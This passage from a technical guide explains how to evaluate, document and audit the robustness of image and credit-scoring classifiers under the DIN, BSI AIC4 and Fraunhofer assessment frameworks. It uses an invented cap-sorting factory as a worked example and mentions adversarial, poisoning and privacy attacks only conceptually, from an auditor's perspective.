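Stephan Hinze, who initiated the specification, says in DIN's summary that it helps companies make their software more resistant to "all conceivable disruptive processes". A company can still overlook a conceivable disruption, as the factory did when it left condensation off its first list of causes.

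### Likelihood and impact

DIN calls the next step "Impact Analysis" in its summary, but the contents list has "Likelihood & Impact Analysis". The difference matters because likelihood can justify a severity level such as σ = 20, or justify leaving it out. Suppose the factory measures its 20 cameras, each of which takes the same number of photographs. Fifteen produce noise of about σ = 5, four of about σ = 10 and one of σ = 20. With the drops from the first noise test, the average is

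0.75 × 1 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.05 × 12 = 1.95 percentage points.

The average loss is well below the 5-point threshold, but the network loses 12 points on photographs from the worst camera. If a mislabelled cap costs only a few cents, the average may be the right measure, because the losses add up across the factory. If that camera checks every cap for one customer, or if a cracked cap can cause injury, its line should have to pass separately. The impact analysis should determine which measure applies before anyone runs the test.

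Averages of this kind do not work for attacks. The share of worn cameras does not depend on the network's weaknesses, but a supplier who finds a logo that makes the network fail will print it on every cap. The likelihood of an attack therefore depends on whether somebody has the motive, access and skill. A low failure rate under random changes to the logo is weak evidence that the network will withstand one.

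DIN has since published DIN/TS 92004 (July 2024), which covers risk identification and analysis throughout the life cycle of an AI system. A provider could also use it to prepare the threat models.

### Robustness evaluation

After these steps, the provider still needs a distance measure, a maximum perturbation strength and a pass mark. Neither DIN's summaries nor the survey by Wang and colleagues reports any of these from the specification, for attacks or for corruption. If the specification sets or requests them, it most likely does so in clauses 5.3.4 and 5.4.4, on robustness evaluation. Otherwise, the provider is free to choose them.

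Siedel and colleagues mention several ways to choose ε, the limit on the size of a perturbation. One is to set it low enough that people can't see the perturbation. This makes sense for a tampered image that has to get past a human inspector, but it is too lenient for a worn camera, which may produce visible noise. Basing ε on measurements of the real disturbance suits the camera better.

Siedel and colleagues propose a third approach, which bases ε on the data. The tester finds the two closest inputs from different classes and sets ε to half the distance between them. Perturbations up to this size cannot make inputs from different classes overlap, so a classifier could in principle label every perturbed input correctly. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, this gives an ε of 27 brightness steps out of 255.

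Suppose the most similar pair of sound and cracked caps differs by at most 36 steps in any pixel. Then ε is 18. The tester adds uniform random noise between −18 and +18, which has a standard deviation of about 10.4, close to the earlier level of σ = 10. The score is the relative change in accuracy:

(accuracy with noise − accuracy without noise) / accuracy without noise

If accuracy falls from 97% to 94%, the score is −3.1%. This score is more useful than one measured at an arbitrary noise level because a better classifier could in theory have avoided the whole loss.

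However, the method depends on a single pair of photographs. If someone mislabels one of two nearly identical photographs, ε shrinks almost to zero. The largest change in any pixel is also a poor measure of translation, because moving a cap by one pixel can turn a dark edge pixel bright while the cap looks the same. ε also doesn't measure how much noise the factory's cameras produce. A sensible plan would base the severity level on the cameras' measured noise and use class separation as a check. If the noise exceeds ε, even the best network might not avoid some errors, and the factory may need better cameras.

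Public benchmarks are another source of test conditions. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) mentions RobustBench for adversarial robustness and WILDS for distribution shift. These benchmarks allow fair comparisons between models, but a provider would still have to show that the benchmark conditions match its threat model.

### Treating the risk

The last step is to reduce the risks found in the evaluation, for example by defending against attacks or making the module itself more robust. For the cap sorter, the provider could train the network on noisy photographs. The factory could also replace the camera whose noise level is σ = 20. The network would stay the same, but there would be no reason to test it at that level.

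A provider that treats the risk to either adversarial or corruption robustness should repeat the evaluations of both. Siedel and colleagues note that training for either one brings only limited or selective improvement in the other. Popular methods of robustness training also lower accuracy on unaltered data, although in their experiments training with a small amount of random noise slightly raised that accuracy.

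Adversarial and corruption evaluations also go out of date for different reasons. Wang and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as an "arms race" that requires continuous defence, so a newly published attack can invalidate an old result even if nothing in the factory has changed. A corruption test stays valid until one of the causes of corruption changes, such as when the factory speeds up the belt or buys different cameras.

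## Preparing evidence for an audit against the BSI catalogues

A robustness result can become invalid whenever the network changes, and some cloud providers retrain their networks every month. BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) is for AI services that providers keep improving with training data. An audit against it therefore covers the provider's processes and controls as well as individual results, and the auditor records the findings in a report for customers.

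Suppose the provider of the cap sorter offers it as a cloud service. Factories upload photographs and receive the labels "sound" or "cracked". The factories can't see how the provider tests the network, but an audit report can describe the tests. The provider no longer knows which cameras took the photographs, and the report can't include that information.

### What the auditor examines

A control is a measure that a provider applies repeatedly to limit a risk. For example, an engineer might run the noise test on the cap service before every release, and a manager would block the release if performance drops by 5 points or more. The auditor would ask for the written rule, the test records and proof that the manager blocked a version that failed.

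BSI allows the same types of audit as under C5, its general cloud catalogue. In a type 1 audit, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. In a type 2 audit, the auditor also judges whether they worked throughout a period. For a type 1 audit, the cap provider could show its rule and one completed test. For a type 2 audit covering a year of monthly releases, it needs twelve test records. If it has only eleven, the control failed once, even if all eleven results are good.

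A control can also operate as designed and reveal almost nothing about the system's robustness. A provider might test with noise of σ = 1 before each of twelve releases, pass every time and keep complete records, while its customers' cameras produce noise of σ = 5 or more. The auditor can object to the test only by comparing it with the provider's own risk analysis, so that analysis matters as much as the records.

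AIC4 contains only AI-specific criteria and is meant to be used with C5 or a comparable catalogue that covers everything else. For example, C5 covers attacks in which someone steals a password and replaces the network, and AIC4 covers those that fool the network with a printed logo. Customers therefore usually need a report on each.

BSI wrote the criteria mainly for deep neural networks, random forests and boosting algorithms (the last two combine many decision trees). Typical uses are classifying images and processing text or speech. BSI did not explicitly focus on federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data, or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A provider that uses either has to adapt and extend the criteria, and should agree on the changes with the auditor before collecting evidence.

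### Attacks under SR-02

The criteria most relevant to perturbation tests are in the sections on Security and Robustness (SR) and Performance and Functionality (PF). According to BSI's published answers to common questions, criterion OIS-06 in C5 requires systematic risk management, and SR-02 in AIC4 requires the provider to include AI-specific attacks in it. The provider must analyse the threats from such attacks and put appropriate safeguards in place.

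The attacks include more than perturbed inputs. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus et al., 2022) lists three types: adversarial, poisoning and privacy attacks. The white paper came from a workshop that BSI organised with the TÜV-Verband (the association of German testing companies) and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI. An adversarial attack on the cap service changes the photograph or the cap. In a poisoning attack, someone slips mislabelled photographs into the training data. A privacy attack extracts information from the finished network, such as a customer's unreleased cap design.

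A perturbation test provides evidence only about adversarial attacks, not poisoning. Poisoning is a particular concern for a service that retrains on its customers' photographs, because a factory that keeps reporting cracked caps as sound could change the labels the service gives other customers. The provider could compare each new version with the previous one on a fixed set of photographs that no customer can influence.

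The threat models that a provider may have prepared for DIN SPEC 92001-2 are also relevant to SR-02, but the move to the cloud changes them. The supplier who prints the logos previously had no access to the network. If anyone can buy an account, the supplier can now upload photographs of its caps, read the labels and adjust the logo until cracked caps pass. It still cannot see the gradients, but some attacks need only the labels and many queries. The plan should therefore state how many queries an attacker could make. If the service allows 10,000 photographs per account per day, an attacker with one account can make 50,000 queries in five days, so a test that stops after 1,000 is hard to justify.

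### Robustness, residual risk and the missing numbers

In its joint summary of the SR and PF requirements on robustness, BSI says the provider must analyse the effects of poor robustness and add safeguards. The provider must also give customers transparent information in the report about what form of robustness the service has, how far the provider ensures it, and what its limitations are.

This summary contains no perturbation family, severity level or pass mark, and no interval for repeating tests. The numbered criteria take precedence over the summary, so a provider should go through the SR and PF sections criterion by criterion and note any stricter wording before the audit. On BSI's description, though, the provider makes the main choices and has to disclose them. For the cap service, the three disclosures might read as follows:

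- The form is corruption robustness against sensor noise and motion blur, and adversarial robustness against changes to the printed logo.
- The extent is a drop of at most 3 points on the test photographs with noise up to σ = 10.
- The limitations are a drop of 12 points at σ = 20 and no tests with condensation on the lens.

BSI's summary does not explicitly require a perturbation test, but the second line, which reports how robust the service is, is hard to write without measurements. The third line covers residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards. A provider has a commercial reason to keep that line short, because reporting a 12-point drop at σ = 20 can make its service look worse than a competitor's that was never tested at that level. A short list of limitations is therefore a reason for customers to ask which conditions the provider tested.

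The PF section also matters for the baseline. A drop of 3 percentage points is hard to interpret without the accuracy on unaltered photographs, and the accuracies with and without noise should come from the same version of the network. If a provider takes 97% from last year's performance report and 94% from this month's noise test, the difference combines the effect of the noise with the effects of a year of retraining.

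BSI recommends that customers request reports at the start and then regularly, for example every year. That interval can be much too long for perturbation test results. Suppose a report covers January to December 2026 and the next one appears in March 2028. If the provider retrains every month, a factory using the service in February 2028 has a network 14 versions newer than the last one in the report. The provider could publish the results of its release tests between audits, which would take little extra work because it already has the records.

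### A claim the auditor can check

"The cap service is robust to noise" gives an auditor nothing to check. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, describe a robustness claim as an assertion that an identified system will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions and according to stated acceptance criteria. The cap provider could write:

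*Version 14 of the cap classifier loses less than 5 percentage points of accuracy when Gaussian noise with σ up to 10 affects photographs from the domain of use.*

The auditor can now ask for evidence on each part of the claim. The version number has to match the test record. The domain definition has to cover the customers' photographs, or the provider has to name the exceptions. The provider also has to support the bound σ = 10 with measurements from real cameras and give a reason for the 5 points that predates the test.

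Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish a test from an audit. A test shows how the system behaves under particular conditions, while in an audit, the auditor has to judge whether the evidence is adequate for the claim. Evidence about one kind of perturbation does not carry over to others, so an auditor cannot use a pass under noise to judge how the system handles blur.

The claim above concerns only the classifier, but a customer uses the whole service. The service may compress each upload and crop it to the cap before passing it to the classifier. If compression turns fine noise into coarse blocks, a test that adds noise after compression misses this effect. The provider should add the noise before the upload, where it occurs in practice.

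Auditors also differ in what they can access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs and observes outputs, from white-box access to the network's weights and outside-the-box access to code, documents and internal results. An auditor of processes and controls needs outside-the-box access most. An auditor can repeat the provider's noise test with only black-box access and the test photographs. Repeating an attack with Projected Gradient Descent requires white-box access, which the provider should arrange in advance if it wants to rely on that result.

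Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings, and their comments led to one more requirement, on external components and supply chains. This requirement matters for cloud services. If the cap provider built its network on another company's image model, the robustness results may no longer hold after that model is updated, even though the provider changed nothing. The survey measured whether practitioners found the requirements relevant and applicable, and nobody has yet shown that audits based on them find more weaknesses.

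### What is left to the customer

BSI's warning that a report alone does not make a service robust enough for a given purpose applies even to a good report. The first factory, where only one camera in 20 had noise of σ = 20, had an average drop of 1.95 points. A second factory with older cameras might take 20% of its photographs at σ = 5, 30% at σ = 10 and 50% at σ = 20. Its average drop is

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.50 × 12 = 7.1 percentage points.

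The first factory is within the 5-point limit and the second is not, although both use the same network and rely on the same report. Neither the provider nor the auditor has made a mistake. The second factory can find this out only by measuring its own cameras and comparing them with the disclosed severity levels. It can't make that comparison if the report contains only the word "passed".

Customers can also run a small test. The second factory could photograph 500 caps with its own cameras, have an inspector label the photographs and upload them. This measures accuracy under real conditions, including any perturbation that the provider did not think of. With 500 photographs and an accuracy of about 90%, the 95% confidence interval is roughly ±2.6 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 90% from 97%. The sample should contain a higher share of cracked caps than the production line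 normally delivers, because at 5% only 25 of the 500 would be cracked. The factory can then calculate the detection rate for each class separately.

According to BSI, the value of a report also depends on the auditor's qualifications and independence and on how complete the report is. A customer should therefore check the auditor's experience with machine learning before reading the results. An auditor who knows only conventional IT security can confirm that the twelve test records exist, but may not notice that they are all for σ = 1.

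### How far can anyone audit robustness?

BSI states in the AIC4 abstract that the criteria set a baseline level of security that independent auditors can "reliably" assess. In later answers to users, it leaves open how far this holds for robustness, because research has not settled many fundamental questions, especially for neural networks. Both statements can be true if the first is about controls and the second about the network's behaviour, but a customer who reads only the abstract will probably expect too much.

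In their white paper, Berghoff and colleagues try to map the difficulty with a "certification readiness matrix". Its rows cover each phase of a system's life cycle and the system's surroundings, such as the organisation that runs it. The columns are security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability and explainability, traceability, and risk management. Each cell has a score from 0 (no auditability) to 10 (full auditability) for how well an auditor can examine the property. A very robust network could still score low on robustness because no accepted method exists to confirm it.

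In the matrix, "robustness" covers natural variations in the input, including those absent from the training data, and "security" covers attacks. The noise test on the caps therefore belongs in the robustness column and the printed logo in the security column. At the October 2021 workshop behind the white paper, traceability, risk management and parts of performance were rated highest because auditors can adapt established methods to them. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work. Berghoff and colleagues thought breakthroughs that would allow full auditability were unlikely in the near future.

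The scores deserve little weight, because the team had not worked out what a system needs for a given score and relied on experience and intuition. It also scored the applications from ten talks separately and used the highest score for each cell, to show what is possible in principle. The table therefore gives an optimistic picture of the field, but robustness was still among the weakest aspects.

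Berghoff and colleagues planned to produce a systematic list of scoring requirements within a year. In June 2023, the BSI presentation *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) still referred to the matrix of May 2022. Von Twickel described it as one layer of a larger comparison, in which several matrices show differences between use cases and changes over time. He also stated that methods and tools for auditing AI either did not exist or were not yet practical enough. The open tasks he listed included common data and scenario databases to make audits comparable. BSI has tried out fixed pass marks for only one use case, in a trial audit of a traffic-sign classifier.

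One speaker at the 2021 workshop explained the low scores more concretely, saying that there was no generally agreed way to assess the robustness of camera-based driving systems and that worst-case definitions might be too conservative. Another noted that well-managed development records help directly with traceability and risk management, but only indirectly with robustness, through acceptance criteria that somebody has to set.

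An auditor can confirm with some certainty that the cap provider tested version 14 at σ = 10 on a certain date and measured a drop of 3 points. It takes expert judgement to decide whether noise was the right perturbation family and σ = 10 the right level. The provider should put most of its effort into explaining the reasons for those choices, because the auditor has the least to compare those reasons with.

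### Is the 2021 edition still current?

In July 2025, BSI's published answers still stated that it had decided not to update AIC4, although BSI also promised in one of them that a future revision would cover federated and reinforcement learning. The decision is the more specific statement, so a provider should plan with the 2021 edition and check BSI's website before signing a contract with an auditor.

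However, BSI published a new edition of the underlying catalogue, C5, on 7 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026*. The audit firm KPMG reports that the new edition replaces C5:2020, has considerably more content and a different structure, and becomes mandatory for assessment periods from 1 June 2027. Providers may use it earlier.

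AIC4 builds on the 2020 edition of C5, so its references may no longer point to the right criteria in C5:2026. A provider preparing for an audit in late 2027 should trace each reference, starting with the one from SR-02 to OIS-06, and agree a list of replacements with its auditor. BSI states that AIC4 also works with other comparable cloud catalogues, which suggests that it can be combined with C5:2026.

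Other organisations continue to use the 2021 criteria. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, matched its own AI controls to AIC4 in *AICM mapping to BSI AI C4 Catalog*, which was open for peer review until March 2025. KPMG also presents AIC4 as a way for providers to demonstrate robustness in line with the EU AI Act, though an AIC4 report does not establish legal compliance. BSI published AIC4 in February 2021, two months before the European Commission proposed the Act, and describes the criteria as not regulatory. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, whereas an AIC4 report can disclose a level that is too low for the system's purpose.

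### The finance catalogue

In June 2025, BSI published a second catalogue, the *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, for a narrower audience of banks and insurers across the EU. It supports the implementation of the AI Act and contains criteria, a process for applying them, and suggested methods and tools for technical and document-based tests. Testers run the system for the technical tests and read the provider's records for the document-based ones.

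BSI's catalogue for AI in finance contains almost 100 criteria in ten thematic areas, according to the consultancy d-fine, and covers security and robustness. Each criterion comes with evaluation requirements, suitable test methods, guidance, possible tools and references to rules such as the AI Act and DORA, the EU regulation on digital resilience in finance. Another consultancy, iason (2025), also reports that BSI links each criterion to articles of the Act. The catalogue came out of a project called AICRIV-Finanz. In its tender, *Projekt 587 TP 1* (2023), BSI sought a contractor to develop and try out test criteria, requirements and methods for AI in finance. According to d-fine, the work used real cases from the sector.

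This format is more specific than that of AIC4. It gives banks suggestions for how to test robustness, while BSI describes the AIC4 requirements in terms of analysis, safeguards and disclosure. However, neither BSI nor the two consultancies mention a prescribed severity level or pass mark. The provider is also free to use methods other than those suggested, so the plan should record which suggestion the provider followed for each robustness criterion and why it departed from the rest.

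If a perturbation method is specified without a severity level, testers can still plausibly apply it in ways that give very different results. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or reject loans, and a tester changes the recorded income in 4,000 past applications (these figures are also invented). Rounding income to the nearest 100 euros changes 12 decisions (0.3%). Lowering it by 5% changes 100 (2.5%). Dividing it by 12, as happens when a clerk enters a monthly salary in the annual income field, changes 2,600 (65%).

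The bank would do better to count the errors in its own records than to set the limit at changes people fail to notice, as is usual for images, because every digit in a form is visible. Even the largest of the three changes is realistic, since it comes from a single common mistake. If clerks confuse monthly and annual income in 0.2% of applications, about 0.13% of all decisions change as a result. That may be tolerable on average, but the affected customers are wrongly refused a loan.

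A lower income can be a good reason to reject an application, whereas noise in the cap sorter's input never turned a cracked cap into a sound one. If an applicant earns 30,000 euros and the form shows 28,500, a rejection may be an error. If another applicant really earns 28,500, the same rejection may be correct. The model receives identical inputs in both cases, so no training can make it decide correctly for both. A bank that finds such cases needs to check the data before they reach the model, for instance against a payslip, and should include that check in the robustness test.

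## Documenting robustness for the Fraunhofer catalogue

A provider that follows the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalog has to account for every disturbance it expects, including those its system cannot handle. The ISO/IEC draft would let the cap factory drop σ = 20 from its plan by narrowing the domain of use to newer cameras. If photographs that noisy could still reach the network, the catalogue would require the provider to explain how the system will intercept them or why it doesn't need to. The catalogue sets no severity levels or pass marks, so the assessment depends mostly on the provider's written argument.

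### From a risk to an argument

The provider starts by estimating how much harm wrong outputs could do, which gives the "protection requirement". For reliability, the requirement is high if an error can injure someone or cause major financial damage, and medium if the worst outcome is moderate financial damage. There is no low category, because if a system's errors did no harm, the provider could replace it with one that gave random answers.

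The provider then identifies the risks and sets objectives for how much remaining risk is acceptable. It turns the objectives into criteria, with a numerical target interval where possible. After that, it presents its evidence, which Poretschkin and colleagues call "measures": the choice of data, the training methods, the tests and the checks during operation. An overall assessment compares this evidence with the criteria.

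For sensor noise on the caps, the argument might run as follows. Old cameras add noise, which sends caps to the wrong bin. The factory tolerates 8% of caps in the wrong bin, so accuracy at σ = 10 has to be between 92% and 100%, and the test gives 94%.

Poretschkin and colleagues leave out fixed thresholds because they want the catalogue to suit every kind of AI application, and a threshold that fits one would be too lenient or too strict for another. They compare a handwriting recogniser that suggests how to complete a word with one that verifies signatures on contracts. This is a good reason not to set one pass mark for both, but without a fixed threshold an assessor can judge the 92% only by the factory's reasons for it.

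Each item in the catalogue carries one or more tags for the type of evidence:

- "Do" stands for documentation. A competent outsider has to be able to see from it why a measure works.
- "Te" stands for a test report, which describes the set-up and the test data as well as the results.
- "Pr" stands for a process during operation. The provider describes the planned steps in detail, even if the system is not yet running.

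All the items in which the provider chooses disturbances, severity levels and target intervals carry only the "Do" tag, so an assessor who reads only the test reports will miss the choices that largely determined the results.

### Regular, disturbed and out-of-domain inputs

The reliability dimension has separate risk areas for three kinds of input. A clear photograph of a cap is a regular input, and a slightly noisy one is a disturbed input. The network should label both correctly. A photograph so noisy that nobody could expect a meaningful label is outside the domain, and the system should detect it instead of acting on the network's label.

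The application boundary separates the last two. Poretschkin and colleagues define it as the level of disturbance up to which the network should process inputs correctly. The provider sets this boundary based on its own risk assessment. If it chooses σ = 10, it has to show good accuracy up to that level and consider detection above it. A lower boundary makes the robustness test easier but leaves more disturbed inputs for the detector to catch.

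In the Fraunhofer catalogue, adversarial examples belong to the same risk area as noise. The BSI workshop's readiness matrix lists attacks under security, whereas Poretschkin and colleagues regard adversarial examples as signs of weakness in a model even when nobody intends an attack. They consider these examples especially relevant for systems with a publicly accessible interface, such as a free online service or a surveillance camera in a public place. The cap service in the cloud would fit this description better than the original sorter inside the factory.

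### The thirteen robustness items

The identifiers of the robustness items begin with RE-R-RO, for the risk area "robustness" within "reliability". The table leaves out this prefix.

| Item | Evidence | What the provider has to supply | What the catalogue offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RI-01: risks and boundary | Do | Expected disturbances, their frequency, intensity and possible damage; the boundary; objectives | Examples of disturbances |
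| CR-01: boundary in figures | Do | A measurable boundary where possible, and at least a description in words | Two example scales: degree of occlusion and signal-to-noise ratio |
| CR-02: robustness in figures | Do | Metrics, and target intervals for each type of disturbance | A duty to justify both |
| CR-03: coverage of the boundary | Do | A measure of coverage where possible, with target intervals | One example, a grid |
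| ME-01: test data | Do | The choice of data and of any method for altering it | A duty to justify, with an example on rotation |
| ME-02: training data | Do | Any special data for robust training, and how representative it is | A duty to justify, with an example on near-collisions |
| ME-03: corner cases | Do | Evidence of a search for difficult or rare inputs | One example, a ball rolling out from behind a parked car |
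| ME-04: training | Do | The link between each disturbance and the training method | Examples of methods |
| ME-05: component test | Do, Pr, Te | Tests for the relevant disturbances, with the values achieved and lessons learned | Neither a value nor an example |
| ME-06: real-world test | Do, Pr, Te | Tests of the complete application, and the target interval used | A duty to justify the interval |
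| ME-07: input monitoring | Do, Pr, Te | Continuous checks of inputs where possible, and the responses | One example, outlier detection, and a duty to justify the method |
| ME-08: output monitoring | Do, Pr, Te | A plausibility check on outputs where possible | One example, a pedestrian apparently moving at 35 km/h |
| OA: overall assessment | Written argument | Proof that the criteria are met, and a list of deviations | A duty to demonstrate |

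The only numbers in these items are examples, namely the pedestrian's speed and rotations of 90° and 45°. A network trained and tested only on photographs rotated by 90° may fail at 45°, so the provider has to discuss whether its test data vary enough to expose such overfitting.

The examples under RI-01 are sensor noise, delayed or poor-quality data transfer, distortion or a displaced object, changes in the environment such as weather, and adversarial examples. The introduction to the risk area also mentions sensor failure and typing errors. Poretschkin and colleagues state that the list is incomplete, so the provider has to look for others.

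CR-02 refers to the list of metrics for regular inputs, which for classifiers includes accuracy, precision, sensitivity (in the factory, the share of cracked caps that the network finds) and specificity (the share of sound caps it accepts). These metrics measure how well a system performs, not how much performance it loses. A target interval for accuracy under noise therefore sets a minimum, which the performance-drop rule in the ISO/IEC draft lacks. Of the two networks compared earlier, only the less accurate one stayed within the drop limit of 5 points, but only the more accurate one meets a target interval of 90% to 100% under noise, because it scores 91% and the other scores 86%.

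### A dirty lens, from risk analysis to overall assessment

A dirty lens isn't among the catalogue's examples, but dust settles on every camera in the cap factory. (All the figures in this case are invented.)

**Risk analysis (RI-01).** The provider needs the frequency and intensity of the disturbance, so it fixes a black-and-white card at the edge of the picture and measures how much contrast the dust removes. Workers clean the lenses every Monday, and the contrast loss is at most 12% by the end of a normal week. If someone skips a cleaning, which happens about five times a year on each line, the loss reaches 25%. One splash of oil removed 60% of the contrast. The damage consists of leaking bottles and returned goods, so the protection requirement is medium.

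**Boundary (CR-01).** The provider sets the boundary at a contrast loss of 25%, because skipped cleanings are normal in a factory. Oil falls outside the boundary. CR-01 allows several levels within the boundary, with different target intervals. The provider uses two levels, one for losses up to 12% and one for losses above 12% and up to 25%.

**Target intervals (CR-02).** The line produces 100,000 caps a day, of which 5,000 are cracked. The contract with the bottling company allows at most 750 cracked caps on any one day (15% of the 5,000) and an average of 600 a day over a month (12%). The network therefore has to find at least 85% of cracked caps after a skipped cleaning and at least 88% in a normal week. The provider also limits the share of sound caps rejected to 5%, because a network that classified every cap as cracked would meet both detection targets.

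**Coverage (CR-03).** The provider divides the contrast loss into five steps and the position of the dust into centre, edge and whole lens, giving a grid of 15 cells. The simplest measure Poretschkin and colleagues suggest is whether each cell contains data points. One photograph per cell would satisfy this measure but would be too few to estimate a detection rate, so the provider sets its own target of at least 100 cracked caps per cell.

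**Data and training (ME-01 to ME-04).** For training, the provider uses a program that reduces contrast evenly across each stored photograph. The network could learn that particular effect, pass a test made with the same program, and still fail on patchy dust. The provider therefore photographs the test caps through dusty lenses taken from the line. As a corner case, it adds caps with a hairline crack directly under a smear.

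For ME-05 and ME-06, the provider tests the network on a bench and then on the running line. The table gives the worst cell at each level.

| Contrast loss | Target for cracked caps found | Bench test | Running line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12% | At least 88% | 89% | 88% |
| Above 12%, up to 25% | At least 85% | 86% | 81% |

On the line, the camera makes up for the lost light with a longer exposure, and the moving caps blur. The bench test could not reveal this because the caps stood still. Poretschkin and colleagues ask for real-world tests because the parts around the network can change its inputs. For regular inputs, they recommend testing, where possible, every combination of parameters, such as colour, variety and size in an apple sorter.

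ME-06 also lets the provider judge the real-world test by the target interval for either regular or disturbed inputs, as long as it justifies the choice. This choice can determine whether the network passes. If the factory expects the network to find at least 90% of cracked caps through a clean lens, the result of 88% fails under the interval for regular inputs but passes under the one for disturbed inputs.

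None of the thirteen items sets a sample size or a margin for sampling error. With 100 cracked caps per cell, the 95% confidence interval is about 7 percentage points either way, so the 86% measured on the bench is weak evidence that the true rate is above 85%.

**Monitoring (ME-07 and ME-08).** During operation, a program reads the contrast card every minute. Another checks the outputs and raises an alarm if the share of caps classified as cracked falls far below the usual 5%, which could mean that the network no longer detects cracks.

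**Overall assessment (OA).** The provider has to record that the result of 81% misses the target. According to Poretschkin and colleagues, a system with a deviation does not automatically fail the assessment. The deviation goes into the summary of the reliability dimension, where the provider or assessor weighs the remaining risk against the protection requirement. This deviation would be hard to defend, because after a skipped cleaning 950 cracked caps a day would get through, 200 more than the contract allows.

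The provider could instead fix the exposure time and repeat the test. It could also lower the boundary to 12%, but then it would need a way to intercept everything above that, which the contrast card already provides. The program that reads the card is conventional software outside the network, so the evidence belongs in the catalogue's safety and security dimension.

A third option is to lower the target from 85% to 80% and write a new justification. The catalogue's procedure puts criteria before evidence, but no robustness item requires the provider to record changes to target intervals. For regular inputs, the provider must document any targets the network missed during development, along with the corrections. This makes a failed trial run harder to hide than under the ISO/IEC draft. A careful provider would keep the same record for disturbed inputs.

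### Inputs beyond the boundary

For the oil splash, the provider addresses the risk area "intercepting errors at model level" (RE-R-IM). The provider has to show how reliably the system detects when its output should not be trusted, rather than how accurate that output is.

Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a voice assistant whose owner speaks a language it was not built for. If the assistant does not recognise the problem, it may mistake the words for an order and buy something. For the Austrian German in the ISO/IEC example, a tester can still measure the drop in performance. Under the Fraunhofer catalogue, the main result would be the share of such recordings that the recogniser rejects.

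The risk analysis has to consider both the worst output and a random one. If the network labelled every cap behind the oil as sound, 5,000 cracked caps a day would reach the bottling company. If it labelled caps at random, about 2,500 would reach the company, and the arm would also throw away about half of the sound ones. The provider also has to justify any decision that some out-of-domain inputs need no detection.

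Each group of inputs then needs a response, such as stopping the line or handing control to a person. The provider also sets requirements for the detector, including an upper limit on missed detections, a maximum response time and, where performance declines gradually into failure, a detection threshold. The catalogue gives no values for these. In the factory, the layout determines the maximum response time. If a cap reaches the arm 0.4 seconds after the photograph, the detector has to finish before then.

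Detection is harder when nobody knows what the unusual inputs will look like. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that even a machine on a conveyor belt can encounter something unexpected, such as a person on the belt. They describe an extrapolation test for such cases. The provider removes a distinct part of its data, such as all photographs of dark caps, and retrains the network on the rest. It then checks whether the detector flags the dark caps as unfamiliar. If it does, the method may also work on caps that are new to the factory, though one successful split is weak evidence for that. Because an easy split produces a good result, the provider has to justify how it splits the data.

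The provider can use the network's own confidence as the detector, but then has to test the confidence estimates on out-of-domain data as well.

### Later procedures and pilots

DIN adopted a similar structure for its technical specification on AI risks, DIN/TS 92004. The contents list of DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) uses four of the catalogue's five risk areas as its headings under reliability, including "Intercepting errors at model level". This suggests that the specification's writers drew on the catalogue, although the contents list names no sources. Because the specification stops at risk analysis, a provider could use it for RI-01 but would have to set and test target intervals by other means.

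The MISSION KI Quality Standard for Low-Risk AI, published in November 2025, goes further towards a complete assessment. This voluntary standard came out of a German federal initiative and is intended mainly for start-ups and smaller companies whose systems fall below the high-risk threshold of the EU AI Act. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, developed it with Fraunhofer IAIS and three other organisations. According to OECD's *MISSION KI*, the criteria draw in particular on the Fraunhofer catalogue, BSI's AIC4 and VDE SPEC 90012.

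The provider again begins with a protection needs analysis and must always examine reliability. It then rates detailed points, called observables, from A (best) to D (requirement not met). The combined rating for each criterion must reach the level required for the protection need, which is an A when the need is high. This rule is firmer than the one in the Fraunhofer catalogue, where people decide case by case whether a deviation is acceptable.

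However, a firmer pass rule doesn't necessarily make the test stricter. OECD describes the ratings by analyses, measures and accepted risks, and mentions no perturbation family, severity level or maximum loss of performance. The cap provider would therefore probably still have to choose the 25% contrast loss and the 85% detection rate itself. It should check this against the observables under "Performance & Robustness". The standard covers resistance to attacks separately, under cybersecurity, so a provider that moves its evidence there from the Fraunhofer catalogue has to divide it.

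Companies can assess themselves, and external validation is optional. In *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), VDE offers to help with the protection needs analysis and the quality assessment, and then to document the results jointly with the customer. VDE's consultants may therefore have helped to choose the test that they evaluated, so readers of such a report need to know who proposed the severity levels.

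*Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026), from Fraunhofer IAIS itself, is the closest of these later works to a published pilot. It uses the company BITMARCK as a case study of how to build the documentation of trustworthy AI into everyday development, with methods that include decision records and a catalogue of metrics. The case covers development processes rather than a perturbation test, but a dated decision record would be a good way to document the choice of 85%. The 2021 catalogue treats robustness as one risk area within reliability, while *Trustworthy AI Operations* calls the whole dimension "robustness" and includes the response to unknown inputs. A contract that requires "robustness according to Fraunhofer" should therefore name the document.

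Automated testing would need more definite requirements than any of these. DKE, the German standards body for electrical engineering and information technology, documented a November 2024 workshop in *SMART Standards für skalierbare KI-Prüfung* (2024). Speakers there presented a plan in which software reads a requirement from a standard, measures the AI system with a standard tool and compares the two. The slides list unambiguous, measurable requirements as a condition. CR-02 does not meet this condition because it tells the provider to define a target interval without supplying one. A program could check the cap network against the provider's own 85%, but it could not determine whether 85% was the right number.

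## Deriving perturbations under automotive safety standards

A car maker starts with a harm, such as a collision with a stationary car, and works back to the conditions that could cause it. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 also derives perturbations from the domain of use, but the vehicle standards further require the developer to show how a disturbed image could lead to dangerous behaviour.

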